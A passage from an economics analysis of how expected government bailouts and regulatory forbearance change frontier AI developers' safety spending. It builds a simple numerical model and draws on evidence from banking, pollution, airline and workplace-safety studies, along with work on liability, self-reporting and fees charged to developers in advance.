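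An expected bailout can make a bank more careful by raising the value of staying in business, which is called the value effect. *Bank Bailouts* (Levy Yeyati and Cordella, 1999) studies a central bank that commits in advance to rescuing banks only in certain circumstances, such as a severe shock to the whole economy. It finds that the value effect then outweighs the moral hazard. A bank can't cause or prevent such a shock, so insurance against one doesn't reward carelessness. *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016) adds that protecting shareholders against a risk they fully control can only worsen their incentives.

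Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, extended the idea to banks that can bring each other down. They compare a careful bank in a fragile system to someone watching their cholesterol on a plane that is likely to crash. In their model, each of two banks chooses how hard to work at monitoring its loans, and if one fails, there is a chance α that the other fails too. Each bank's own chance of success is then

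q = (1 − α)m / (c − αm),

where m is the owners' profit from success and c measures how costly the monitoring is. If m is 80 percent of c, a bank with nothing to fear from its neighbour chooses q = 80 percent. If α is one half, it chooses only about 67 percent. A bailout that stops the contagion makes the monitoring worth more, though any profit that it leaves to the owners of the failed bank weakens the effect.

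AI developers may depend on each other in a similar way. Trout argues that an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer has less reason to be careful if a careless rival could ruin it anyway. The state could therefore increase safety effort by promising to protect the other developers after an accident, as long as it didn't also rescue the company that had the accident.

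A commercial rescue has these benefits only if the owners gain from it. If the state wipes out the shareholders, as it did at General Motors, the prospect of a rescue adds little to the value of their shares, so V barely rises. Harsh terms discourage carelessness about accidents, but they also remove most of the increase in V.

The state must also be able to distinguish commercial failures from accidents. After a serious accident, customers would leave and lenders would refuse new loans, so the developer would soon face a commercial crisis too. A government that had promised not to help would then be under the same pressure to break its promise as the one that had promised not to build levees. In the model, promising a commercial rescue makes the developer safer overall only if the owners think there is less than a 20 percent chance that the rescue would also cover accidents. At exactly 20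 percent, they expect to lose 0.8 × 1,000 = 800, the same as with no rescue.

### Two ways to go bankrupt

The base model assumes the developer can always afford safety work. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric dropped that assumption in a 2017 paper that Trout discusses. In their model, a company can become insolvent because its profits are poor or it has to pay for an accident, and its owners then lose all its future profits as well as its current assets.

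If liability is the main threat, the company may take more care than society would want, for example when an accident would do 300 of harm but destroy a company worth 800. If poor profits are the main threat, the company takes less care than we would expect from judgment-proofness alone, because every dollar it spends on safety brings it closer to running out of money.

The base model can include the second case. If each billion spent on safety raises the chance of commercial failure by 0.1 percentage points, it costs the owners 1.8 billion, which is the billion itself plus 0.1 percent of 800 billion. They then stop spending when the chance of an accident is 0.225 percent instead of 0.125 percent. If the state fully covered commercial failures, and only those, the owners would again spend until the chance of an accident was 0.125 percent, even if V didn't change.

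Evans and Gilpatric's result depends on safety being purely a cost to the company. That makes sense for accidents that harm outsiders, but customers may pay more for a product that is less likely to harm them. They also assume that profits cluster around a single typical level. Several AI start-ups seem closer to a company that has staked everything on one new product and may either make large profits or fail. Such a company's care can rise and fall unpredictably as its assets grow.

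Trout thinks that for many AI start-ups, falling behind competitors is a more pressing threat than a rare and uncertain liability. If so, they resemble the companies that neglect safety because profits are poor, and a commercial safety net might make them safer. But it would help less than it does in the model, because paying a developer's debts doesn't restore its lead over competitors.

### Evidence from polluters, airlines and factories

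The closest real-world test of protection after an accident concerns parent companies whose subsidiaries pollute. US appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution, until the Supreme Court gave parents stronger protection in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The ruling changed the law only in regions where courts had been tougher on parents. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) therefore compares the change in pollution in those regions with the change elsewhere.

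Stronger protection for parents led to a 5 to 9 percent increase in subsidiaries' toxic emissions. The subsidiaries invested less in pollution control, and there was no sign that they produced more. Akey and Appel also found that the increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries. This fits the judgment-proof explanation well, since those subsidiaries are the least able to pay for a clean-up themselves. The increase is much smaller than the doubling in the model, but the ruling changed only one of the costs of polluting.

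*New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, from the Strategic Management Society, describes a much larger association, with each extra layer in a company's structure associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence of causation, because companies with dirtier operations may be more likely to add layers.

Lenders also respond to liability. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) studies the 2008 *Apex Oil* decision, which made some companies' creditors bear the cost of certain kinds of pollution. After the decision, bond prices fell and the interest margins on loans widened. The decision also gave creditors of companies near bankruptcy a financial reason to press for lower emissions. A bailout that protected an AI developer's lenders after an accident would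 remove a similar reason for them to press for safety.

Evidence that financial trouble makes companies less safe supports the other side of the model. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, so that the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profits. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents, a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The basic estimate was borderline significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record. This makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The link was strongest for small airlines, with no clear effect for large ones.

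However, Madsen's later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Perhaps managers are most tempted to cut corners when a financial target is just within reach. If that is true of AI developers, the riskiest one may be a company about to miss a revenue goal, and a bailout for bankrupt companies wouldn't help it.

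Studies disagree about how debt affects workplace safety. Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* examined 5,492 government inspections of 793 US plants between 1972 and 1987. More profitable companies had fewer serious safety violations, as Rose's results suggest. But among companies with low profits, those with more debt also had fewer violations. Fear of bankruptcy may have made their managers more careful, or they may have shifted towards safety measures that outsiders can easily check.

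Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, counted injuries instead. In US data for 2002 to 2009, a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's debt relative to its assets was followed by 5.6 percent more injuries the next year. They suggest that a company short of money may cut safety spending in ways that hurt workers without breaking any rule an inspector checks. They also note that the earlier study had a small sample and didn't fully control for lasting differences between plants. Injuries seem the better measure, since a plant can pass an inspection and still be dangerous.

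Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and large swings in oil prices. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. Different companies were exposed to each event, so a single hidden factor is unlikely to explain all three results. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, similarly found that companies had more spills after losing financial resources and fewer after gaining them.

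Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, tracked about 350 US companies before and after they filed for bankruptcy. Their rate of releasing water pollutants beyond permitted limits rose by 50 percent as they approached bankruptcy, then fell back after filing to its level from well before. Like a bailout, bankruptcy protection gives a company relief from its creditors, and the timing suggests that such relief can improve safety.

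Together, these studies make it plausible that rescuing a developer from commercial trouble would make it safer. But they measure the effect of having money, not of expecting a rescue. A developer that expects help next year may still be short of cash today, unless investors lend to it because of the expected rescue. The harms in these studies are also fairly common, and companies can learn from them and regularly lose money to them. A developer with plenty of cash might fix frequent faults and still neglect a disaster that has never happened.

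### Charity hazard

Charity hazard can weaken safety incentives even if the state doesn't rescue the company. Trout's account of it covers containment work, relief for victims, and favourable loans or contracts that help an important industry recover. Unlike relief for victims, such loans and contracts can benefit the owners even after an accident too large for the company to pay for. If the owners expected this help to restore a quarter of the company's value after an accident, they would stand to lose 600 instead of 800, and the risk would rise from 0.125 to 0.167 percent.

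Containment and relief matter more in accidents that the developer could survive. Suppose an accident would do 300 of harm and the developer would have to pay for all of it. The developer would accept a 0.33 percent risk of the accident. If it expected the state to cover 100 of the cost without asking for repayment, it would accept a 0.5 percent risk.

The state could charge for this protection in advance, but the price has to depend on how careful the developer is. A flat annual fee doesn't change safety spending in the model, because the developer pays the same fee however much it spends on safety. If the fee equals the expected cost of the bailout, 0.02e^(−x)bV, the owners bear the whole expected loss of 800 again and the risk returns to 0.125 percent. A fee that also covered the harm to everyone else would reduce the risk to 0.01 percent.

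Trout says governments find such prices hard to set. The US terrorism insurance programme charges essentially flat rates, and only after an attack, and there is evidence that it has created moral hazard among insurers. But private companies have also bought more insurance because of it, so a predictable promise of state help can lead companies to take on more of the risk themselves.

An accident could also turn the public against the industry. Trout points out that a bailout becomes less likely as a regulatory backlash becomes more likely. A developer that expects a backlash therefore has less reason to count on a bailout.

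### Cheaper capital and faster scaling

An expected bailout can affect safety even if nothing ever goes wrong. Lenders who think the state will repay them accept lower interest rates, so the developer can borrow more and build larger models sooner. Economists distinguish between how carefully someone does something and how much of it they do. A driver, for example, can create more risk by driving carelessly or by driving more. Cheap capital mainly increases how much the developer builds, so it isn't obviously moral hazard.

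In the base model, faster scaling doesn't have to make an accident more likely. Suppose it doubles the chance that a release with no safety work causes an accident, from 2 to 4 percent. The developer then spends another 0.7 on safety, which keeps the chance of an accident at 0.125 percent. The owners still have 800 to lose, so they accept the same risk as before.

This reassuring result assumes that a developer can make up for having less time by spending more money. Some safety research has to wait for the results of earlier research, and a developer in a hurry may get less protection from each billion it spends. If each billion bought only half as much protection, so that the risk fell as 0.02e^(−x/2), the developer would accept a 0.25 percent chance of an accident, the same as with a 50 percent chance of a bailout in the original model. Larger models might also do more damage. If H doubled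 to 20,000, the owners would still have only 800 to lose and would spend no more on safety, so society's expected harm would double.

Cheap capital can also make a company more careful. Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez point out that lower interest payments leave the owners with more profit if the company succeeds, which gives them more reason to avoid failure. But a guarantee also weakens the discipline that comes from lenders who can see the risks and charge for them. In Cordella and colleagues' model, a guarantee increases care only if the share of lenders who can't see the risks is greater than the company's chance of success. More than 95 percent of lenders would have to be uninformed for a bank that is 95 percent likely to succeed, but just over 40 percent would be enough for an AI start-up with a 40 percent chance.

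That result takes the amount of borrowing as fixed. When companies choose how much to borrow, Cordella and colleagues found that guarantees always lead to more debt and more risk. If the AI developer's owners replace half of their 800 stake with borrowed money, they have only 400 to lose. Lenders who expect the state to repay them even after an accident have no reason to object. Although nobody has promised the owners anything, the chance of an accident doubles to 0.25 percent.

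Competition also affects how a developer spends cheap funding. Trout expects rivals to spend heavily on problems that put customers off, such as chatbots that make things up, because solving them wins business. Preventing a rare disaster brings no such advantage. In a survey that Trout cites, 70 percent of machine-learning researchers said that safety research should get more priority.

Cheap capital distorts a developer's safety effort if it makes the developer scale faster than its safety research can keep up, or if it replaces the owners' money with debt that the state is expected to repay. If it only lowered the developer's interest rate without changing its models or schedule, it would be a subsidy, and the owners would have slightly more reason to be careful.

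## How expected forbearance changes a developer's safety choices

The developer in the last section could neglect safety and lose nothing unless an accident happened. A regulator with the power to restrain the developer can make unsafe conduct costly before anyone is hurt. If an inspector finds that a developer skipped its tests for dangerous capabilities, the regulator can delay the release until the developer runs them, and the developer loses revenue and time.

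The revenue a developer would lose if it were caught skipping tests can be much smaller than the cost of an accident and still affect its choices, because an inspector is far more likely to notice skipped tests than the skipped tests are to cause a disaster. The threat of losing revenue also works on a judgment-proof company, meaning one that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. A developer worth $800 billion couldn't pay for $10 trillion of harm, but it would still have reason to avoid losing $40 billion of revenue.

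The threat of enforcement affects a developer's safety choices only if the developer believes it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses and found that an enforced minimum safety standard leads to more spending on safety. Tsoy's analysis assumes that the standard is enforced, and it covers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

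Pollution data show how much a firm's belief in enforcement can affect its compliance. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 US pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their own discharges every month, so the data include unpunished violations, which were the majority. In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, so most of the effect seems to have come from the regulator's reputation. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

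Shimshack and Ward checked whether the mills had simply hidden more of their violations after a fine. They compared reports made with and without an inspector present and found no significant difference. A bigger problem with applying their findings to AI is that mills mostly choose how much to discharge and can measure it, while a developer may not know how dangerous its model is.

An effective threat takes few resources because the regulator seldom has to carry it out. In *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) made this point about companies that rarely break the rules, estimating that an extra sanction against them deters ten times as many violations as one against frequent violators. A regulator that issues few orders may therefore be either very effective or very lenient.

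### Adding a regulator to the model

The model can include this threat with a few more invented numbers, again in billions of dollars. Suppose that the regulator finds unsafe practice with a chance of 0.5e^(−x), where x is safety spending. Restraint then costs the developer R = 40 in lost revenue and time, unless the regulator forbears, which the developer thinks will happen with chance f. The developer now minimises

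x + 0.02e^(−x)(1 − b)V + 0.5e^(−x)(1 − f)R,

where b is still the chance of a bailout after an accident and V = 800 the value of the company. As long as the developer spends anything on safety, this gives

chance of an accident = 1 / [(1 − b)V + 25(1 − f)R].

The 25 is the probability that the regulator finds the unsafe practice (0.5) divided by the probability that the practice causes an accident (0.02). A halt that costs 40 therefore deters the developer as much as an accident that costs 1,000.

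| Protection the developer expects | Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.6 | 0.056% | 5.6 |
| Certain bailout only | 3.0 | 0.10% | 10 |
| Certain forbearance only | 2.8 | 0.125% | 12.5 |
| Both, certain | 0 | 2% | 200 |

Forbearance does more damage than a bailout in this example, but the ranking depends on the sizes of V and R and on the chance of detection. The bailout would do more damage if a halt cost less than 32, or if the regulator had less than a 40 percent chance of catching a developer that spent nothing on safety. A regulator that rarely inspects anyone deters developers little to begin with, so its forbearance removes little deterrence.

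The second protection does far more damage than the first, in either order. Adding a guaranteed bailout to a strict regime raises society's expected harm by 4.4, and adding guaranteed forbearance instead raises it by 6.9. Adding either one when the developer already has the other raises it by almost 190, because only the two protections together leave the owners with nothing to lose from carelessness.

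Nobody can be certain of either protection, but the two together still raise accident risk far more than either does alone when each is only likely. A 90 percent chance of a bailout alone gives an accident risk of 0.093 percent, and a 90 percent chance of forbearance alone gives 0.11 percent. A 90 percent chance of each gives 0.56 percent. If the people in charge also counted a disaster as a personal loss of 5,000, as some founders might, both protections at full strength would raise the risk only from 0.015 to 0.02 percent.

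The model assumes that a bailout would not also cover the cost of a halt. If it did, a guaranteed bailout alone would lead the developer to spend nothing on safety.

Leniency may not save the regulator work. Suppose the developer is sure of a bailout and the regulator lets half of the unsafe practice it finds go unpunished. The developer then cuts its safety spending until the regulator finds unsafe practice twice as often, so the regulator issues as many orders as a strict one would, and accidents are twice as likely. *Capital Forbearance in the Bank Recovery and Resolution Game* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2022) reports a similar result in a model of banks that are short of capital. Banks that expect forbearance have less reason to raise new capital, and a supervisor who finds intervention costly may end up intervening in more of them.

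### The incentive effect and the direct effect

So far, forbearance has made accidents more likely through its incentive effect, which is that a developer who expects it spends less on safety. Forbearance also has a direct effect, because a dangerous AI system goes ahead when the regulator would otherwise have stopped it. Only the incentive effect is moral hazard. In the model used here, the regulator's intervention costs the developer money but never prevents an accident, so the direct effect is left out.

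Each effect can occur without the other. If the regulator unexpectedly lets a faulty release go ahead, all the extra risk comes from the direct effect. A developer may also wrongly count on forbearance and have its release halted. There is then no direct effect, but the expectation was still harmful because the regulator might have missed the problem.

The direct effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that a halt always prevents the accident and that the regulator is no more likely to catch a release that would go wrong than any other. A strict regulator would then prevent only about 1.4 percent of accidents by a developer that spends 3.6 on safety, because it would seldom find anything wrong. It would prevent half of the accidents by a developer that spends nothing, cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. Actual enforcement therefore prevents the largest share of accidents when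 the threat of it has failed to make the developer careful.

A bailout has no direct effect of this kind because it comes after the accident. Leaving out the direct effect therefore understates the harm from forbearance.

### Why managers may care more about being halted

In the model, the developer is a single decision-maker who cares about the owners' money. But managers make most safety decisions, and they may fear a halt more than the owners do.

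Timing is part of the reason. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who argues that companies find it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents, because managers keep their posts for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter. A disaster that might happen once in several decades will probably happen after the managers who cut corners have left, but a halt would affect them while they are still in charge.

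A developer that halts can also lose its place at the frontier. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, writes that the first developer to release a very capable model may gain a larger share of the market, easier access to capital and perhaps geopolitical influence. During a three-month halt, competitors would release new models, and some customers and researchers would leave. The state could later repay the developer's lost revenue, but it could not restore its lead. The consequences may be worse for a start-up. Trout expects that a start-up that stalls could lose its investors and either shut down or have to sell itself to owners who want faster growth.

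Suppose managers weigh an accident half as heavily as owners do, because they may have left before it happens, and weigh a halt twice as heavily. In the model, they accept a 0.042 percent risk if they expect neither a bailout nor forbearance. Being certain of a bailout raises this to 0.05 percent, while being certain of forbearance raises it to 0.25 percent, about six times the original risk.

Evidence from banks suggests that managers care about keeping control. Martynova and colleagues cite research showing that limits on executive pay gave US banks a reason to leave the government's 2008 rescue programme early.

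The difference between managers and owners is limited. Many AI executives and researchers hold shares in their companies, so they would share the owners' losses after an accident, and a long halt would hurt the owners badly too. Still, the difference means that the race between developers has two opposite effects on safety. It gives managers a reason to skip slow safety work, but it also makes them more afraid of a halt if they expect the regulator to order one.

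### What rivals learn from forbearance

When a regulator spares one developer, the others probably notice, just as the pulp mills responded to fines on their neighbours. Suppose the regulator is certain to spare one of five identical developers because of its military contracts. If the other four conclude that they have an even chance of being spared too, the accident risk of each rises from 0.056 to 0.077 percent. Those four increases add up to more than the increase at the favoured developer.

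Competition can offset some of the benefit of enforcement. In *Enforcement Spillovers*, Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2017) studied monthly pollution data for several hundred large US manufacturers. A penalty against one plant reduced pollution at other plants under the same state regulator, even in other industries. But it increased pollution at nearby plants in the same industry under a different regulator, probably because they took over some of the penalised plant's sales. By a rough estimate, this increase offset as much as 70 percent of the improvement at other plants within the state.

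By the same reasoning, forbearance could make a favoured company's rivals produce less, and so pollute less, because the favoured company takes business from them. Evans and colleagues show that this depends on how the companies compete. If one company competing aggressively makes it more profitable for the others to do the same, forbearance towards one makes the others less careful, both through competition and through the regulator's reputation.

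The AI race looks more like this second kind of competition. Friedman argues that a developer that moves computing power and money into safety on its own risks losing ground to rivals that don't, so each may cut corners even if all would prefer to slow down. He quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised they would come with or without him. If developers think like this, letting one skip a safety test pressures the rest to skip it too.

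Developers may also become harder to restrain if they all neglect safety. Martynova and colleagues describe a "too-many-to-resolve" problem in banking: the cost of intervening rises so steeply with the number of weak banks that regulators are less likely to intervene in any one of them when others are weak too. Similarly, an AI regulator could probably halt one leading developer, but halting all of them would cut off most of the people and businesses that use AI. A developer therefore has less to fear from breaking a rule when its rivals are breaking it too.

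Even if the regulator halted every developer, none would fall behind the others, unless some were beyond its reach. An industry-wide pause could have a large direct effect on safety, but it would be a weak punishment for any one company's carelessness. To give each developer a reason to take care, the regulator has to treat careful and careless developers differently.

A familiar argument for forbearance is that halting a developer at home may help a less careful competitor abroad. The leakage that Evans and colleagues found makes this a serious concern. But even their high estimate of leakage offsets only part of the improvement at other plants, and it doesn't count any improvement at the penalised plant.

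### Could leniency make developers safer?

A better argument for leniency is that it encourages honest reporting. Regulators depend on developers for much of what they know about AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if a model's dangerous properties are what bring it under regulation, developers will have a reason not to look for those properties or disclose them. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.)

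A regulator can encourage developers to report unsafe practice without giving up the threat of punishment. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies schemes in which people who report their own violations face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Suppose the regulator would catch half of all unsafe practice and impose a halt costing the developer 40. It could offer developers that report themselves a shorter delay costing just under 20. Reporting would then cost slightly less, on average, than keeping quiet. Developers would have almost the same reason to avoid unsafe practice, and the regulator would hear about all of it instead of half.

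There is some evidence that offering leniency to companies that report their own violations can work. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. This suggests that regulators were right to move enforcement resources away from them. But Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports that companies keep such promises mainly because regulators are watching them. A developer that expects leniency whatever it does is also in a very different position from one that must report violations to get it.

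Harsher penalties can also make concealment more attractive. Suppose hiding test results would halve a developer's chance of being caught. In the model, this would be worth up to $0.33 billion to the developer if a halt cost 40, and $0.44 billion if a halt cost 80. Even so, a developer that hides its results under the harsher penalty accepts a 0.056 percent risk of an accident, the same as an honest developer under the milder one. Doubling the penalty weakens the incentive to take care only if it leads the developer to cut its chance of being caught by more than half. But concealment also leaves the regulator less able to stop a dangerous release.

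Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies according to their size, for example by covering those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer could not then escape oversight by avoiding tests. It might still hide a bad result that would lead to a halt, so the regulator would need to carry out inspections and penalize concealment more heavily than the original fault.

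Expecting strict regulation might also make developers hurry. Schilling (2017), in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, showed in a model that depositors may run on a bank more often if the regulator will step in after fewer withdrawals, because they want to get their money out first. By analogy, a developer that expects strict licensing to begin in January might release a half-tested model in December. The analogy is limited, because bank depositors are in a very different position from AI developers. The regulator could also remove much of the reason to hurry by applying the new rules to models already in use.

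Enforcement can sometimes damage confidence in the regulator. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) argues that when one bank fails, depositors may doubt the regulator's competence and withdraw money from other banks it supervises, so it can be best to show forbearance privately. An AI regulator that withdrew a model it had approved might similarly make people doubt its other approvals. But customers who lose trust in an AI model don't cause a sudden collapse as depositors can, and forbearance would leave a dangerous model in use to protect the regulator's reputation. The developer that benefited would also know about the leniency, even if secrecy kept its rivals from finding out.

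The regulator may also be wrong about the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that experts disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, and that judging a model is especially difficult during training, when some of those properties are likely to emerge. Friedman adds that developers usually have more expertise and money than regulators, whose rules may be out of date by the time they take effect. A regulator that overestimates the risk may set standards too strictly, and Tsoy notes that strict standards reduce profits and could slow the adoption of AI or drive a provider out of the market.

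If the regulator's findings were unrelated to real safety, its halts would be random and would give developers no more reason to take care than if it never halted anyone. The accident risk in the model would be 0.125 percent in both cases, and forbearance would avoid pointless halts. This is a good reason not to act on worthless evidence, but regulators will more often have imperfect evidence that is still informative. A halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 0.4 percentage points, counting only the developer's loss of 40 and the 10,000 of harm from an accident. Customers' losses from the halt would raise that threshold.

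A regulator that doubts its evidence, or its own willingness to impose a long halt, may do better with a smaller penalty that it will use. In the model, the accident risk is 0.095 percent when every finding of unsafe practice leads to a delay that costs the developer 10, and 0.11 percent when only one finding in ten leads to a halt that costs 40. The penalty must still cost the developer something, since the pulp mills showed no detectable response to formal notices alone.

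## Why irreversible harm changes the comparison

In the model so far, a state could restore the owners' $800 billion after any accident. That assumption is reasonable for a cyberattack that shuts hospitals for a week. After an engineered pandemic that killed a third of the population, there might be no working treasury to pay anyone, and no payment would bring back the dead. Such harm is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it or compensate for it with money.

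The possibility of irreversible harm supports an argument that forbearance distorts developers' safety choices more than bailouts do:

1. Having to pay after an accident disciplines a developer only up to the value of its assets, and only if there are still courts and people to sue.
2. An expected bailout can therefore remove only that limited discipline, and after the worst accidents no state could provide one.
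3. Restraint can stop a dangerous model before it does any harm.
4. Forbearance removes restraint.

The argument is strong for accidents that nobody could pay for. It is much weaker for accidents costing a few billion dollars, and it depends on regulators seeing danger in time.

### Liability or regulation?

A bailout weakens liability, the duty to pay for harm after it happens, while forbearance weakens safety regulation. Which does more damage therefore depends partly on whether liability or regulation would have worked better.

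Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Liability usually costs less to run because courts act only after harm occurs, and it works well when a company understands its own risks better than a regulator could. Regulation works better when the company couldn't pay in full or might never face a lawsuit.

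Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put this into mathematical form. Under liability, a company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, h the harm it would do, y the company's assets and q the chance that victims sue. Society would want the company to minimise x + p(x)h. The company takes too little care if it is judgment-proof or might escape a lawsuit. A regulator can order more care, but in this model it doesn't know how much harm each company could do. It has to set a single standard, which is too strict for some companies and too lax for others.

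In Shavell's numerical example, companies could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If they have assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued, liability alone works better than regulation alone. The best policy uses both, and regulation can then require less care ($70, compared with about $86 without liability). If they have assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of being sued, regulation alone works better than liability alone, and adding liability achieves nothing.

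A frontier AI developer worth $800 billion that caused $10 trillion of harm could pay for only 8 percent of it, while even the poorest companies in the example could pay for 60 percent of the largest harm.

The chance of a lawsuit may be low too. Shavell points to harms that are hard to trace, appear only after many years, or are spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing. AI could cause harm in all of these ways. If a terrorist used several companies' models to design a pathogen, the victims would struggle to prove which model had made the difference. After a global catastrophe, there might be no courts to hear their claims. The owners would still lose their $800 billion, but from having no customers left rather than from legal liability.

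Developers usually understand their models better than regulators do, which counts in favour of liability. But this advantage shrinks if they underestimate the danger. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argued that the most successful AI developers are likely to be those that underestimate the risks most. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overvalued the item most. Trout also doubted that making developers liable for much more than $200 billion would make them more careful, and expected them to reduce their activity instead. If that is right, liability would be of limited use against the worst risks even if developers had unlimited assets.

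### Charging developers in advance

A developer that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe might still be able to pay a fee equal to the expected harm. In the base model, such a fee would lead the developer to cut the risk to 0.01 percent. The expected harm, and therefore the fee, would then be $1 billion, which the developer could easily afford.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a fee of this kind. Developers would have to pay the government for each training run above a certain level of computing power. Experts, including the developers, would regularly estimate the chance of various disasters, and their estimates would set the fee. To encourage honesty, the government would pay respondents more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. It could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The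 money would help fund safety research.

Trout calls this insurance, but for the very worst risks it would work purely as a tax because, as Trout notes, governments are also judgment-proof for existential risks.

The fee is a good reply to the claim that payment can discipline developers only up to their assets, but it is hard to make the fee depend on how careful each developer is. Trout criticises the old US fees for nuclear plants because they depended on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could lower them only by building smaller plants. A fee based mainly on computing power would have a similar flaw. The survey would need to ask about individual developers, and the experts might know little about those developers' safety work or all make the same mistake.

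A government that didn't want to slow down an important developer could also cut such a fee or delay collecting it. The fee would make up for much of the weakness of liability only if developers expected the government to enforce it.

Trout also discusses the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents of the kind that tend to accompany uninsurable risks. This would make bailouts more harmful, because a government that rescued a developer after a small accident would cancel the penalty for risking a catastrophe.

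### Accidents that no state could repair

To include the limits of bailouts in the model, let s be the share of accident risk that comes from accidents after which a state could still rescue the owners. The chance of an accident becomes

1 / [(1 − sb)V + 25(1 − f)R],

where, as before, b is the chance of a bailout, f the chance of forbearance, V = 800 the value of the company and R = 40 the cost of a halt. Suppose that s is a quarter. A certain bailout then protects the owners from a quarter of their expected loss of 800, and they still stand to lose 600.

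| Protection the developer expects | Accident risk if a state could always rescue the owners | Accident risk if it could do so for only a quarter of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.056% | 0.056% |
| Certain bailout only | 0.10% | 0.0625% |
| Certain forbearance only | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| Both, certain | 2% | 0.167% |

The bailout now adds about 0.007 percentage points to the risk, while forbearance adds 0.069, about ten times as much. The bailout would do more damage than forbearance only if a halt cost the developer less than 8, or if the regulator had less than a 10 percent chance of catching a developer that spent nothing on safety. When a state could always rescue the owners, those thresholds were 32 for the cost of a halt and 40 percent for the chance of being caught.

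Having both protections is also much less dangerous than before, because the owners always have something to lose. But a bailout still matters more if the developer already expects forbearance. It then adds 0.042 percentage points, six times what it adds under a strict regulator.

The figure of a quarter is invented, and the real share could be much higher. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk might do by late 2030. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm. This supports focusing on the worst accidents less strongly than it seems to, because the survey counted a financial loss as catastrophic if it exceeded $100 billion, and a rich country could survive a loss of that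 size and still have money for a bailout. The experts also gave substantial probability to lower levels of harm, including losses of between $1 million and $10 billion. These figures are beliefs about the future, not accident rates, but they suggest that survivable accidents are common enough to matter.

If 90 percent of the accident risk came from accidents after which a state could still rescue the owners, a guaranteed bailout would raise the risk to 0.093 percent, and both protections together would raise it to 1.25 percent. Liability can also work well for these survivable accidents, because a large developer could pay for $5 billion of harm, and there would still be courts and victims to make it pay. If the regulator knew little about the risk, a bailout could then easily do more damage than forbearance.

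Expecting a bailout after a small accident can also make a catastrophe more likely. The model assumes that the same safety work prevents both. For example, good security stops both petty criminals and terrorists from stealing an AI system. If a developer pays for security mainly because it fears ordinary theft, but expects the state to cover the losses, it may leave the system open to terrorists. This wouldn't happen if developers used completely separate measures against small and large accidents.

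Bailouts can also affect the risk of catastrophe through borrowing. Suppose a bailout is certain to happen and covers a quarter of the accident risk. If cheap loans replace half of the owners' stake, as in the earlier example, the bailout raises the chance of an accident to 0.077 percent, compared with 0.0625 percent without the loans. This triples the damage done by the bailout, although forbearance still does more damage.

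### The value of being able to wait

Deaths cannot be spread across many people and years the way financial losses can. If a regulator closes a bank too late, the deposit insurer can recover its losses over many years from other banks and taxpayers. Even the billions lost through delay in the savings and loan crisis could be spread thinly across a country the size of the United States.

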